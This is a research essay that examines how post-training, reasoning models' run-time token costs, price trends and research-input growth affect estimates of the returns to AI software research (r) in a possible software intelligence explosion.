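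Recent models may make this problem worse. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to Pachocki's data for METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that the logarithm of perplexity, which is this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Larger training runs alone would move OpenAI further along the old curve. But if better pretraining methods caused part of the change, a curve fitted to models from before 2026 would be the wrong baseline for newer ones.

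For large gains, the comparison model may also be one that nobody could train. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and synthetic text would probably change how scores rise with compute. In some cases, no amount of pretraining would match the gain. A plain language model can't browse the web however large it is, so on a task that requires browsing, the gain from adding a browser can't be meaningfully expressed as a saving in training compute. Davidson and colleagues left out several agent techniques for this reason.

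A gain measured at one scale is also not a reliable guide to gains at other scales. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved more for the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. The pattern also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results are a reason to doubt that reasoning training multiplies effective compute by the same factor in every model.

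The size of the gain can also depend on how success is measured, which a single figure doesn't show. In their experiment, reinforcement learning helped a lot when a model had one attempt at each puzzle. When it had 16 attempts and needed only one success, the larger models barely improved, and extra pretraining often helped more. The same training could therefore have a compute-equivalent gain that is large on one measure and close to 1 on the other.

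### A controlled comparison

Davidson and colleagues called for experiments that train models with and without an improvement and keep everything else the same. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger model's answers. They had the larger model answer the same questions twice, once with its reasoning written out and once without. They then fine-tuned students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on each set of answers and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

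Students that had learned to reason usually scored higher than plain students of the same size. On open-ended maths questions, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters scored 55 percent, slightly more than a plain student with 14 billion. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, however, reasoning lowered the smallest student's score from 50 to 44 percent.

The written-out reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers, so training on it took more compute. At equal compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning, or better. In open-ended maths, for instance, a student with 7 billion parameters trained on plain answers matched one with 1.5 billion trained on reasoning, and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Reasoning became competitive only on open-ended questions and in students with at least 7 billion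 parameters.

This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure of 10. Boizard and colleagues' training compute figures appear to cover fine-tuning alone, since the ratios follow from the size of the students and the length of the answers. Pretraining the larger student would have taken several times as much compute as pretraining the smaller one, and a compute-equivalent gain includes that difference. The experiment also used distillation from a stronger model, whereas o1 was produced by reinforcement learning. But it shows that the same improvement can look like a large saving or a loss, depending on which compute the researcher counts.

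### From single gains to a yearly rate

Calculating r requires a growth rate, so the time taken to achieve the gain of 9 also matters. If it took one year, software grew by 2.2 log points a year from this source. If it took three years, the rate was 0.73 log points a year.

Most gains also compare a technique with having no technique at all, whereas growth depends on how much better the new methods are than last year's. If G(t) is the gain from the best post-training available in year t, measured on the same pretrained model, then

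yearly growth = [ln G(t₂) − ln G(t₁)] ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the best post-training methods of 2024 gave the same gain as multiplying training compute by 4, and those of 2026 the same gain as multiplying it by 36. Post-training then improved ninefold in two years, or threefold a year, which is 1.1 log points a year. Treating the whole factor of 36 as progress since 2024 would give 1.8 log points a year, which is too high because it includes the gain from methods that already existed in 2024.

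The gains from separate techniques overlap, so combining them doesn't solve the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, chain of thought was worth about a 9-fold increase in training compute and a verifier more than a 26-fold increase. Multiplying these gives more than 230, but both techniques reduce reasoning errors, and the two will fix some of the same errors. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are much lower than the product, though they had too little data to test this.

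AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, shows how a technique's effect can depend on what is already in place. Its developers added six techniques to a model one after another, and its success rate rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Three of the six slightly lowered the score when added. All six together had a gain of about 6, which is little help in predicting what any one of them would contribute to a different system.

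Some techniques can also provide a gain only once. A company that adopted majority voting in 2023 couldn't get the same gain from it again in 2024, and Davidson and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a much better way to choose among answers than taking the most common or highest-rated one. Tool use and training data seem to leave more room for improvement.

Measuring a yearly rate properly would mean applying the best post-training methods from different years to the same pretrained model, running the same tests, and counting all the compute. Davidson and colleagues left this for future research. The only published figure so far is Anthropic's informal estimate.

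## Does thinking longer at run time count as better software?

A compute-equivalent gain counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. This omission is large for reasoning models, since Epoch AI found that extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20.

On fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson's feedback loop depends on how much research the chips can do in a day, so the compute used for each piece of work matters as much as its quality. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on models that need less compute. If a technique makes each agent use 15 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a fifteenth as many agents, and total output rises only if each agent does more than 15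 times as much useful work.

### A ninefold gain for fifteen times the tokens

Suppose a plain model falls short of a target score on a science exam. Its developer could train a larger plain model with 9 times as much compute, or give the existing model reasoning training, after which it writes 15 times as many tokens per answer.

The larger model generates no more tokens than before, but each token takes more compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for allocating training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training text grow by the same factor. Training compute is proportional to their product, so 9 times as much compute means 3 times as many parameters and 3 times as much text. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the compute needed to process a token is proportional to the size of the model, at least when the text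 is short. The larger model therefore needs 3 times as much compute per token.

| Model | Training compute | Cost per token | Tokens per answer | Cost per answer | Answers a day from the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plain model (misses the target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Larger plain model | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 500 |
| Reasoning model | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

The reasoning model needed one-ninth of the training compute to match the score of a larger non-reasoning model. However, it uses five times as much compute per answer, so a fixed set of chips can produce only a fifth as many answers.

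A compute-equivalent gain of G lets a model match one that would use √G times as much compute per token. Thinking therefore saves compute at run time only if it multiplies the number of tokens by less than √G. With a ninefold gain, the break-even point is 3 times the tokens, and breaking even at 15 times the tokens would require a gain of 225. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to breaking even with extended thinking off. Its gain was roughly 3.2, which allows 1.8 times the tokens, and it wrote two to three times as many as its predecessor. With extended thinking on, its gain was about 10, which allows 3.2 times the tokens, but it wrote 20 to 60 times as many.

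The comparison changes if training compute also counts. If the plain model's training compute is one unit, and we ignore the modest amount added by the reasoning training, the larger model takes 9 units to train, 8 more than the reasoning model. The totals become equal at 11 units, when the reasoning model has used 10 units answering questions and the larger model has used 2 answering the same ones. A developer with a few hard problems would save compute by choosing the reasoning model, but a company that runs its model day and night as a research staff could easily have enough questions that the larger model would use less compute in total.

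Real models don't follow the Chinchilla rule closely. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, which reduces the compute needed to run them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 9 times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, since both models activate only part of the network at a time. When the alternative to thinking longer is a model that takes so little extra compute to run, thinking has even less room to justify the compute it uses.

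The data still give a result similar to the worked example's. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, Ruiloba Portilla's group of models with more training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while the group with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (He reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but his token counts give 14.) If the models with less training used 3.2 times less compute per token, as the Chinchilla rule implies, they used about 4.5 times as much run-time compute to reach the score. The groups contain models from different dates, though, so some of the difference may come from newer methods.

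### When longer thinking is a gain

A fivefold loss doesn't mean that reasoning training made AI software worse, because a developer can switch the thinking off, and the loss is only relative to a larger plain model that somebody has to train first. If that model exists, the developer can use it for every task it does more cheaply than the reasoning model, which then adds nothing on those tasks.

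Reasoning is a clear gain when a few extra tokens replace a much larger model. It is also valuable when it makes possible a task that no available model could do before, but a ratio of costs can't measure that gain. For example, OpenAI's o1 outscored GPT-4.5 on a broad capability index despite less pretraining. On problems that only o1 could solve, there was no cheaper correct answer to compare with its expensive one.

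Expense still limits how much longer thinking can improve performance. Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that compute has to grow exponentially to keep performance rising at a constant pace. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, in models from every period he examined. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores usually plateau at a higher number of tokens. A higher score can reflect better software if the token budget is unchanged, but it mostly reflects more spending if it comes from a larger budget.

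Token budgets also grow because longer jobs take more work, which is less worrying. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests comparing the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose last year's model did a $100 programming job for $2, and this year's does a $1,000 job for $20. The cost has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 2 percent as much as a person, so a developer could repeat the improvement. If the larger job cost the AI $800, there would be little room to spend more before a person became cheaper.

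Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a hypothesis, because the charts in the essay use invented data.

Some researchers leave running costs out on purpose. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B is more capable than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much compute to train. It also costs more to use, because it writes many more tokens at about the same price per token. Scher still counts this as progress because he is interested in catastrophic risks, where whether an AI can do something at all matters more than whether it costs a few dollars. He cites a study in which AI-written cyberattacks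 cost about $24 per success.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected in the comments that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability, but no longer is because of reasoning models. He thinks running costs matter for economically useful work. Shah's objection is the stronger one for a feedback loop on a fixed number of chips, because the compute one AI researcher uses to generate tokens is unavailable to another.

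### The falling price of a fixed score

A measure that includes thinking is the cost of getting a model to a given score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. They did this for prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted the equation

log(cost of the whole test) = a + b × (log-odds of a right answer) + c × time

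The coefficient c measures how fast the cost changes for models with the same score. A model that costs half as much per token as another but writes twice as many tokens has the same total cost, so it does not count as an improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues' main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. For the remaining models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate software progress from these prices, they made two corrections. First, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. This reduced the fall on GPQA Diamond to 4.6-fold a year. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The result for competition maths was almost the same, 3.3-fold.

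A fall of 3.2-fold a year is 1.17 log points, close to the 0.99 that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. The match is partly a coincidence, since the figures cover different years and different kinds of compute. It also depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-corrected figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85-fold, which would mean that costs rose slightly. They argue that developers also design models for speed and for other tasks, so a model that looks expensive on one exam isn't evidence of slow progress. Their argument is reasonable, but the 3.2-fold estimate still depends on 35 data points from the best performers.

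The hardware correction could also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, but according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30 percent, which would leave a 3.5-fold software gain. The correction could also be too small. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. If chips are improving faster at running agents than their raw speed suggests, some of the apparent software progress comes from hardware.

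Much of post-training shows up in this measure. The price falls when fine-tuning lets a small model reach a score that used to require a large one, or when a developer teaches a reasoning model to reach its answers in fewer steps. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), thinks the main cause of the fall is distillation from ever better large models into small ones. If so, the price leaves out an important cost, that of training the large models. Training small models on extra text also makes each answer cheaper by using more training compute. Some of the yearly 3.2-fold gain may therefore depend on growing training budgets, which a fixed stock of chips couldn't provide.

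The price measure is weakest on new abilities, because when a model reaches a score for the first time, there is no earlier price to compare it with. The cost of running the record-holding model also rose 3- to 18-fold a year. To see how much of the improvement came from higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose with and without holding cost fixed. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in competition maths, where it lowered the yearly rise from 2.6 to 2.2. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helped more in maths and programming, and that it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

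The rate also varies with difficulty. Before any correction for hardware, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Other estimates are even less stable. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index fell by a median of 73-fold a year, without removing hardware gains or profit margins. When he instead weights the trends by their precision, he gets 32,000-fold, or 27-fold if he leaves out a single score level.

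### Two conditions instead of one

A cheaper answer and a newly possible one don't have the same effect on research, and a single r treats them alike. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would let some number of first-year computer science students do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities:

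- Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from each unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. If efficiency rises but capability doesn't, the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. With a fixed number of people and chips, sustained acceleration requires both of the following:

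efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) ÷ (growth of research input) > 1

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks) ÷ [(1 − σ) × (growth of research input)] > 1

σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, halving the human-only share would raise the maximum possible research output almost sixfold, assuming unlimited AI labour for everything else.

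For efficiency, he gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' 1.17 log points a year. The other half goes to three estimates based on training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for gains in language models that don't depend on scale. The average is 0.92. Staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the efficiency returns are

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

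with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Half the weight is on studies that leave out language-model post-training, so the result includes only part of its effect. With the price data alone, the returns would be 1.36.

The share of research that AI can do is harder to observe. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, and from how METR's test tasks vary in length. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After he removes the growth due to larger training runs, the human-only share shrinks by 1.16 log points a year, and the capability returns are

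1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate of how tasks vary in length rests on only 15 tasks of more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits it to all tasks of more than one hour, the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. The results were:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
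| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, which describes past AI development. Different ranges would change the figure. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. The share of draws meeting both conditions rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

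### Where reasoning gains belong

Tadepalli draws an unusual boundary between capability and efficiency. When an AI gets better at a task it could already attempt, Eth and Davidson call that a capability improvement. Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency improvement, because he assumes that doing a given task better is equivalent to doing it with fewer resources. In his model, capability rises only when AI becomes able to do another task.

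If reasoning training helps a model write better code with the same amount of compute, the gain counts as efficiency. If the model needs 15 times the tokens for an improvement that a larger model would provide with 3 times the compute, the training adds nothing to efficiency. It may still add to capability if the model can now debug a training run that no model could debug before. Much of the gain from early reasoning models probably counts as capability. Efficiency also rises as developers find ways to get the same results with less thinking.

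Adding all of a ninefold compute-equivalent gain, or 2.2 log points, to efficiency growth would therefore be a mistake. It would ignore the extra tokens and treat new abilities as additional workers. It would also count some gains twice, because the price data and METR's time horizons already include reasoning models. Assigning the gain to efficiency rather than capability can change whether the estimate shows progress continuing to accelerate. With efficiency returns of 1.07, doubling capability returns from 3.45 to 6.9 would not change that result, because the lower of the two returns sets the limit.

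The model has one level of efficiency for all automated tasks, so a task that AI can do only with a huge amount of thinking counts the same as one that needs little. The model could therefore overstate how much an ability that requires a lot of thinking would contribute to the feedback loop.

Tadepalli names several other limits. His model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't slow progress. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, which leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also assumes that some work always remains for people, so it can't describe what happens once AI does all the research.

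The data also come from different periods. The staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the estimates from training go back to 2012. If companies were hiring faster or slower during the period of the price data, 0.86 is the wrong number to divide by. Tadepalli allows for growth in research input of between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year, so efficiency growth of 0.92 gives returns from 1.44 down to 0.80.

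## How do post-training gains enter the calculation of r?

Suppose that a year of work on pretraining lets a model match one trained with 2.8 times as much compute, and that a year of work on post-training is worth another tripling. Together they multiply effective compute by 2.8 × 3 = 8.4. In log points the product becomes a sum, 1.03 + 1.10 = 2.13. Because r is a ratio of growth rates in log points, post-training adds a term to the numerator:

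r = [g(pretraining) + g(post-training)] ÷ g(R)

R has to cover the research effort behind both terms. Compared with an estimate based on pretraining alone, and with the same R, r rises by a factor of

1 + g(post-training) ÷ g(pretraining)

In this example, r only roughly doubles, even though post-training triples effective compute each year. The gain also has to recur, since a technique that gives its whole benefit in one year adds to growth only in that year.

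### When the rates don't simply add

The sum is correct if post-training multiplies effective compute by the same factor for every starting model. But in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from post-training.

Suppose, for example, that each log point of effective pretraining compute raises the post-training gain by 0.2 log points, and that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year (1.44 log points) while pretraining methods improve 2.8-fold a year (1.03 log points). The post-training gain would then grow by 0.49 log points a year even without new post-training ideas. Buying more chips accounts for 0.29 of those log points, which would disappear if hardware were fixed.

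The gains can also overlap. If a developer adds worked solutions to the pretraining text, the model may learn some of what reasoning training would have taught it. The combined gain would then be smaller than the product of the two separate gains.

A more basic mistake is to add post-training to a growth rate that already includes it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The estimate uses benchmark scores, which reflect post-training as well as pretraining, so multiplying it by another factor of 3 would count post-training twice. The estimate is more useful as a check. If pretraining methods account for a factor of 2.8, a factor of about 2.1 is left for everything else. Including that remainder would raise r by a factor of 1.7, though the sixfold and 2.8 figures come from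 different tests and periods.

The total is hard to split more finely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived within the same few months. A jump in scores from that time can't be divided between them without further evidence.

### Anthropic's threefold a year

Eth and Davidson based their case for raising r by up to a factor of 2 mainly on a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that could fit two years of normal progress into one, so Anthropic needed a figure for normal progress. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024:

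4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

Anthropic cites Epoch AI's research for the 4.2 and the 2.8. It calls the 3 an "informal estimate" and has published no derivation for it. Eth and Davidson conclude that r should double if post-training and algorithms improve at similar rates.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it has no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, so it schedules new safety tests after six calendar months of such improvements.

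Tripling every year would also require a 729-fold gain over the whole six-year period, equal to the combined effect of three techniques worth a factor of 9 each with no overlap. That may be possible in maths, where single techniques have reached a factor of 9. It is harder to believe for AI's work in general, since some of the same techniques did not improve translation.

However, the period ends before the first reasoning models, so the estimate is little evidence of how fast progress has been since then. Anthropic repeated the figure of 3 in May 2025, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the calculation. The policy's example of normal progress multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold improvement in algorithms, without a separate term for post-training. This is only an illustration, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic has revised its estimate.

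### Davidson and Houlden's six numbers

The most explicit attempt to include post-training in r is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). It starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it five times:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1.4 |
| More capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
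| No growth in compute for experiments | − 1 | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns that worsen over time | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The result is the return to cognitive labour alone. A doubling of software here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI, which is Eth and Davidson's definition.

This definition explains the factor of 2 for capability. Doubling training efficiency lets a developer train a better model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden asked how many doublings in the number of copies would be equally useful. They settled on 2, giving more weight to toy machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, than to studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

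For post-training, they had arguments on both sides but no measurement. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting make models more capable and can let them think faster, but improving these methods without improving the underlying model may bring steeply diminishing returns. They don't derive the 1.45, which is close to the geometric mean of 1 (no effect) and 2 (Eth and Davidson's upper figure). A similar adjustment in an appendix shortens the doubling time of training efficiency from 8 or 9 months to 6. If pretraining methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a factor of 1.45 means that post-training improves about 1.6-fold a year, far less than Anthropic's threefold.

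The remaining adjustments lower r. A growing stock of chips has let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year, and that increase would stop if hardware were fixed. Davidson and Houlden kept the reduction modest for two reasons. They think the most valuable experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, and developers' capacity to run those has not grown. They also think experiments are much less of a bottleneck for post-training.

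Larger hardware may also have given researchers new easy discoveries at each scale. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden used an OpenAI study that tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition. In that study, training efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's estimate, which gives the factor of 9/16.

Finally, they assumed that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero as it does so. An r of 1.7 then falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They expected three of these by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

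Davidson and Houlden treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60 percent. They acknowledge that their model doesn't separate post-training from pretraining. As far as they can tell, this doesn't bias the results in either direction.

### What if the post-training factor is wrong?

Davidson and Houlden didn't publish results for other post-training factors. The following rerun is a new calculation, which replaces 1.45 with a variable m and keeps their other adjustments as proportions. The reduction for experiments becomes a factor of 0.75, and the one for worsening returns a factor of 0.7:

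r = 1.4 × 2 × m × 0.75 × 9/16 × 0.7 ≈ 0.83 × m

The table also converts each factor into a yearly rate of post-training progress, assuming pretraining progress of 2.8-fold a year. The last column uses the same kind of range as Davidson and Houlden, a log-uniform distribution from a third of the median to three times the median.

| Post-training factor (m) | Yearly improvement in post-training | Median r | Probability that r is above 1 |
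|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.83 | 41% |
| 1.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.45 | 1.6-fold | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.8-fold | 1.65 | 73% |

Without post-training, the median is below 1. It crosses 1 if post-training improves about 1.2-fold a year, or about 1.3-fold if the last step always subtracts 0.5 instead of 30 percent. Anthropic's estimate could therefore be much too high and the median would still exceed 1. But this holds only if the later reductions are right, and they should themselves depend on post-training.

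The clearest case is the reduction for worsening returns, which Davidson and Houlden calculated from the pace of pretraining alone, about a tenfold improvement every two years. If post-training makes software improve 1.45 times as fast, software improves by 4.35 factors of ten by 2030 instead of 3. This brings it closer to its limits, so r loses 43.5 percent instead of 30, and the median falls to 0.97. At a post-training factor of 2, r loses 60 percent and ends at about 0.95. No post-training factor lifts the median above 1 in this version, because faster progress also brings an earlier slowdown. The result assumes that pretraining and post-training share the same ten factors of ten of possible improvement. If post-training has separate room to improve, the loss is smaller.

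### Do experiments hold back post-training less?

Davidson and Houlden's remark about experiments matters for the reduction from 4 to 3, a cut of about a quarter that they applied to all software research together. If post-training research needed no reduction, pretraining research would need a 36 percent reduction to keep the same average. The final median would then be 0.70 instead of 0.83 without post-training, and 1.8 instead of 1.65 at a factor of 2. A larger share of post-training would therefore raise the median more than the simple rerun suggests.

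The remark applies better to prompting and scaffolding than to reasoning training, which researchers may be able to test only on large models. Post-training runs are also growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes OpenAI's strategy for GPT-5 as scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

The reduction of a quarter may also be too small for either kind of research. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden assume that cognitive labour accounts for half of software progress and experimental compute for the other half. If both inputs had grown at the same rate, holding compute fixed would halve r. The median would then be 0.8, even with the post-training factor of 1.45. Ho and Whitfill's discount of about two-thirds would lower it further.

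There is even less evidence for applying the hardware factor of 9/16 to post-training. Both studies behind it concern training image recognition models. They also cover different years, 2012 to 2019 for OpenAI and 2012 to 2022 for Epoch AI, so some of the gap between 16 and 9 months may be unrelated to hardware scale.

### Counting the same gain twice

Eth and Davidson's two upward adjustments, for post-training and for capability, overlap. Their examples of capability improvements include fine-tuning on human feedback and prompting a model to think step by step, which are both post-training techniques. They reasonably argue that these techniques make AI more useful in ways that efficiency doesn't capture. But an estimate that applied both factors of 2 in full would risk counting part of the same improvement twice. They also warn in a footnote that developers can use a gain in training efficiency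 to get a faster model or a more powerful one, but can't use all of it for both.

Davidson and Houlden's version mostly avoids this problem, because their factor of 2 converts training efficiency into copies. A post-training gain measured in training compute needs the same conversion as a pretraining gain, so multiplying 1.4 by 1.45 and then by 2 is consistent.

The conversion is wrong for post-training gains that aren't measured in training compute. One of Davidson and Houlden's reasons for the 1.45 is that post-training can allow faster thinking. A technique that halves the compute needed to run a model directly doubles the number of copies, so it is worth one doubling of software, but multiplying by 2 would count it as two doublings. If the whole post-training adjustment came from such savings, it would add 0.63 to the 2.8 instead of 1.26, making the total 3.4 instead of 4 and the final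 median 1.0.

Reasoning models present the opposite problem. The model in the previous section's example has a compute-equivalent gain of 9 but uses 15 times as many tokens. At Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate, a ninefold gain in training compute is equivalent to running 81 times as many copies. But each copy now takes 15 times as much compute, which leaves a gain of 81 ÷ 15, or about 5.4. That is 2.4 doublings of software instead of 6.3, less than half of the apparent progress. The 5.4 is also uncertain, because the exchange rate comes from evidence about capability in general, not about reasoning training.

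Davidson and Houlden also tried counting only reductions in the compute needed to run a model, leaving out gains in capability. They lowered the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1, since a fourfold gain in training efficiency should reduce the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques applied after pretraining, such as distillation, storing weights at lower numerical precision, and sending easy tasks to smaller models. They concluded that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

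That comparison is too favourable, because it omits the reductions for fixed experiment compute, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns. Together these remove about 70 percent of r in the main estimate. Applying them here would lower r from between 1 and 2 to between about 0.3 and 0.6. Compressing a finished model probably takes fewer large experiments than designing a new one, so a smaller reduction may be fair. But even if r starts at 2, it stays above 1 only if the reductions remove less than half of it.

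## What research effort must be counted against these gains?

If the numerator includes gains from post-training, the denominator has to include the people, chips and data that produced them, over the same years. Because r compares growth rates, leaving out an input biases the estimate only if that input grows faster or slower than the inputs counted, as happens when a company moves researchers from pretraining to post-training.

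Suppose a laboratory has 90 researchers on pretraining and 10 on post-training. A year later it has 120 and 80, so its total staff has doubled. During that year, better pretraining and better post-training each multiply effective compute by 1.5. If the year is typical, r depends on what a researcher counts:

| Gains counted | Staff counted | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.81 ÷ 0.69 | 1.2 |
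| Pretraining | All | 0.41 ÷ 0.69 | 0.6 |
| All | Pretraining | 0.81 ÷ 0.29 | 2.8 |
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 0.41 ÷ 0.29 | 1.4 |

For the laboratory's software as a whole, r is 1.2. Counting only the pretraining gains but the entire staff halves it, a flaw in Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI. Counting all the gains but only the pretraining staff more than doubles it. Dividing the growth of a broad capability measure by the growth in the number of papers on language processing would be a similar mistake, because the number of papers seems to have grown more slowly than the companies' own inputs.

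Counting only one company's staff can overstate or understate the growth in research effort. The count leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, but also outside suppliers and AI agents, which may have grown much faster. It is also difficult to match each year's effort to the gains it produced, because research improves models after a delay. Training tasks bought in 2025 may first improve a model released in 2026.

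### Work that headcounts miss

Reasoning models learn from problems that people prepare. Engineers build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project with a bug, with tasks for the model and a way to check whether it succeeded. Post-training also uses contractors, who write problems and example answers, and graders, who score the model's attempts. Many of these people work for data vendors, so they don't appear in a laboratory's headcount, and they seldom publish papers.

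Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a data vendor, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. By comparison, OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries. Ho and Whitfill's formula has terms for staff and compute but none for purchased data.

These figures give the size of the spending, but r depends on how fast it has grown. If data spending has grown at the same pace as everything else, adding it leaves r unchanged. Suppose data accounts for a quarter of the research budget and has grown by 2 log points a year, while staff and compute have grown by 1. Adding data then raises input growth from 1 to 1.25 and lowers r by a fifth.

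Experiment compute is also hard to assign to particular gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during the year to a record in August. The company's available compute had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear how much AI help contributed to the record. OpenAI also moves chips quickly between projects. In the week after the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, Astra-class models' share of the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell sharply, and other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity. An estimate that covers all of a company's software can use the company's total research compute, which removes the need to track such shifts.

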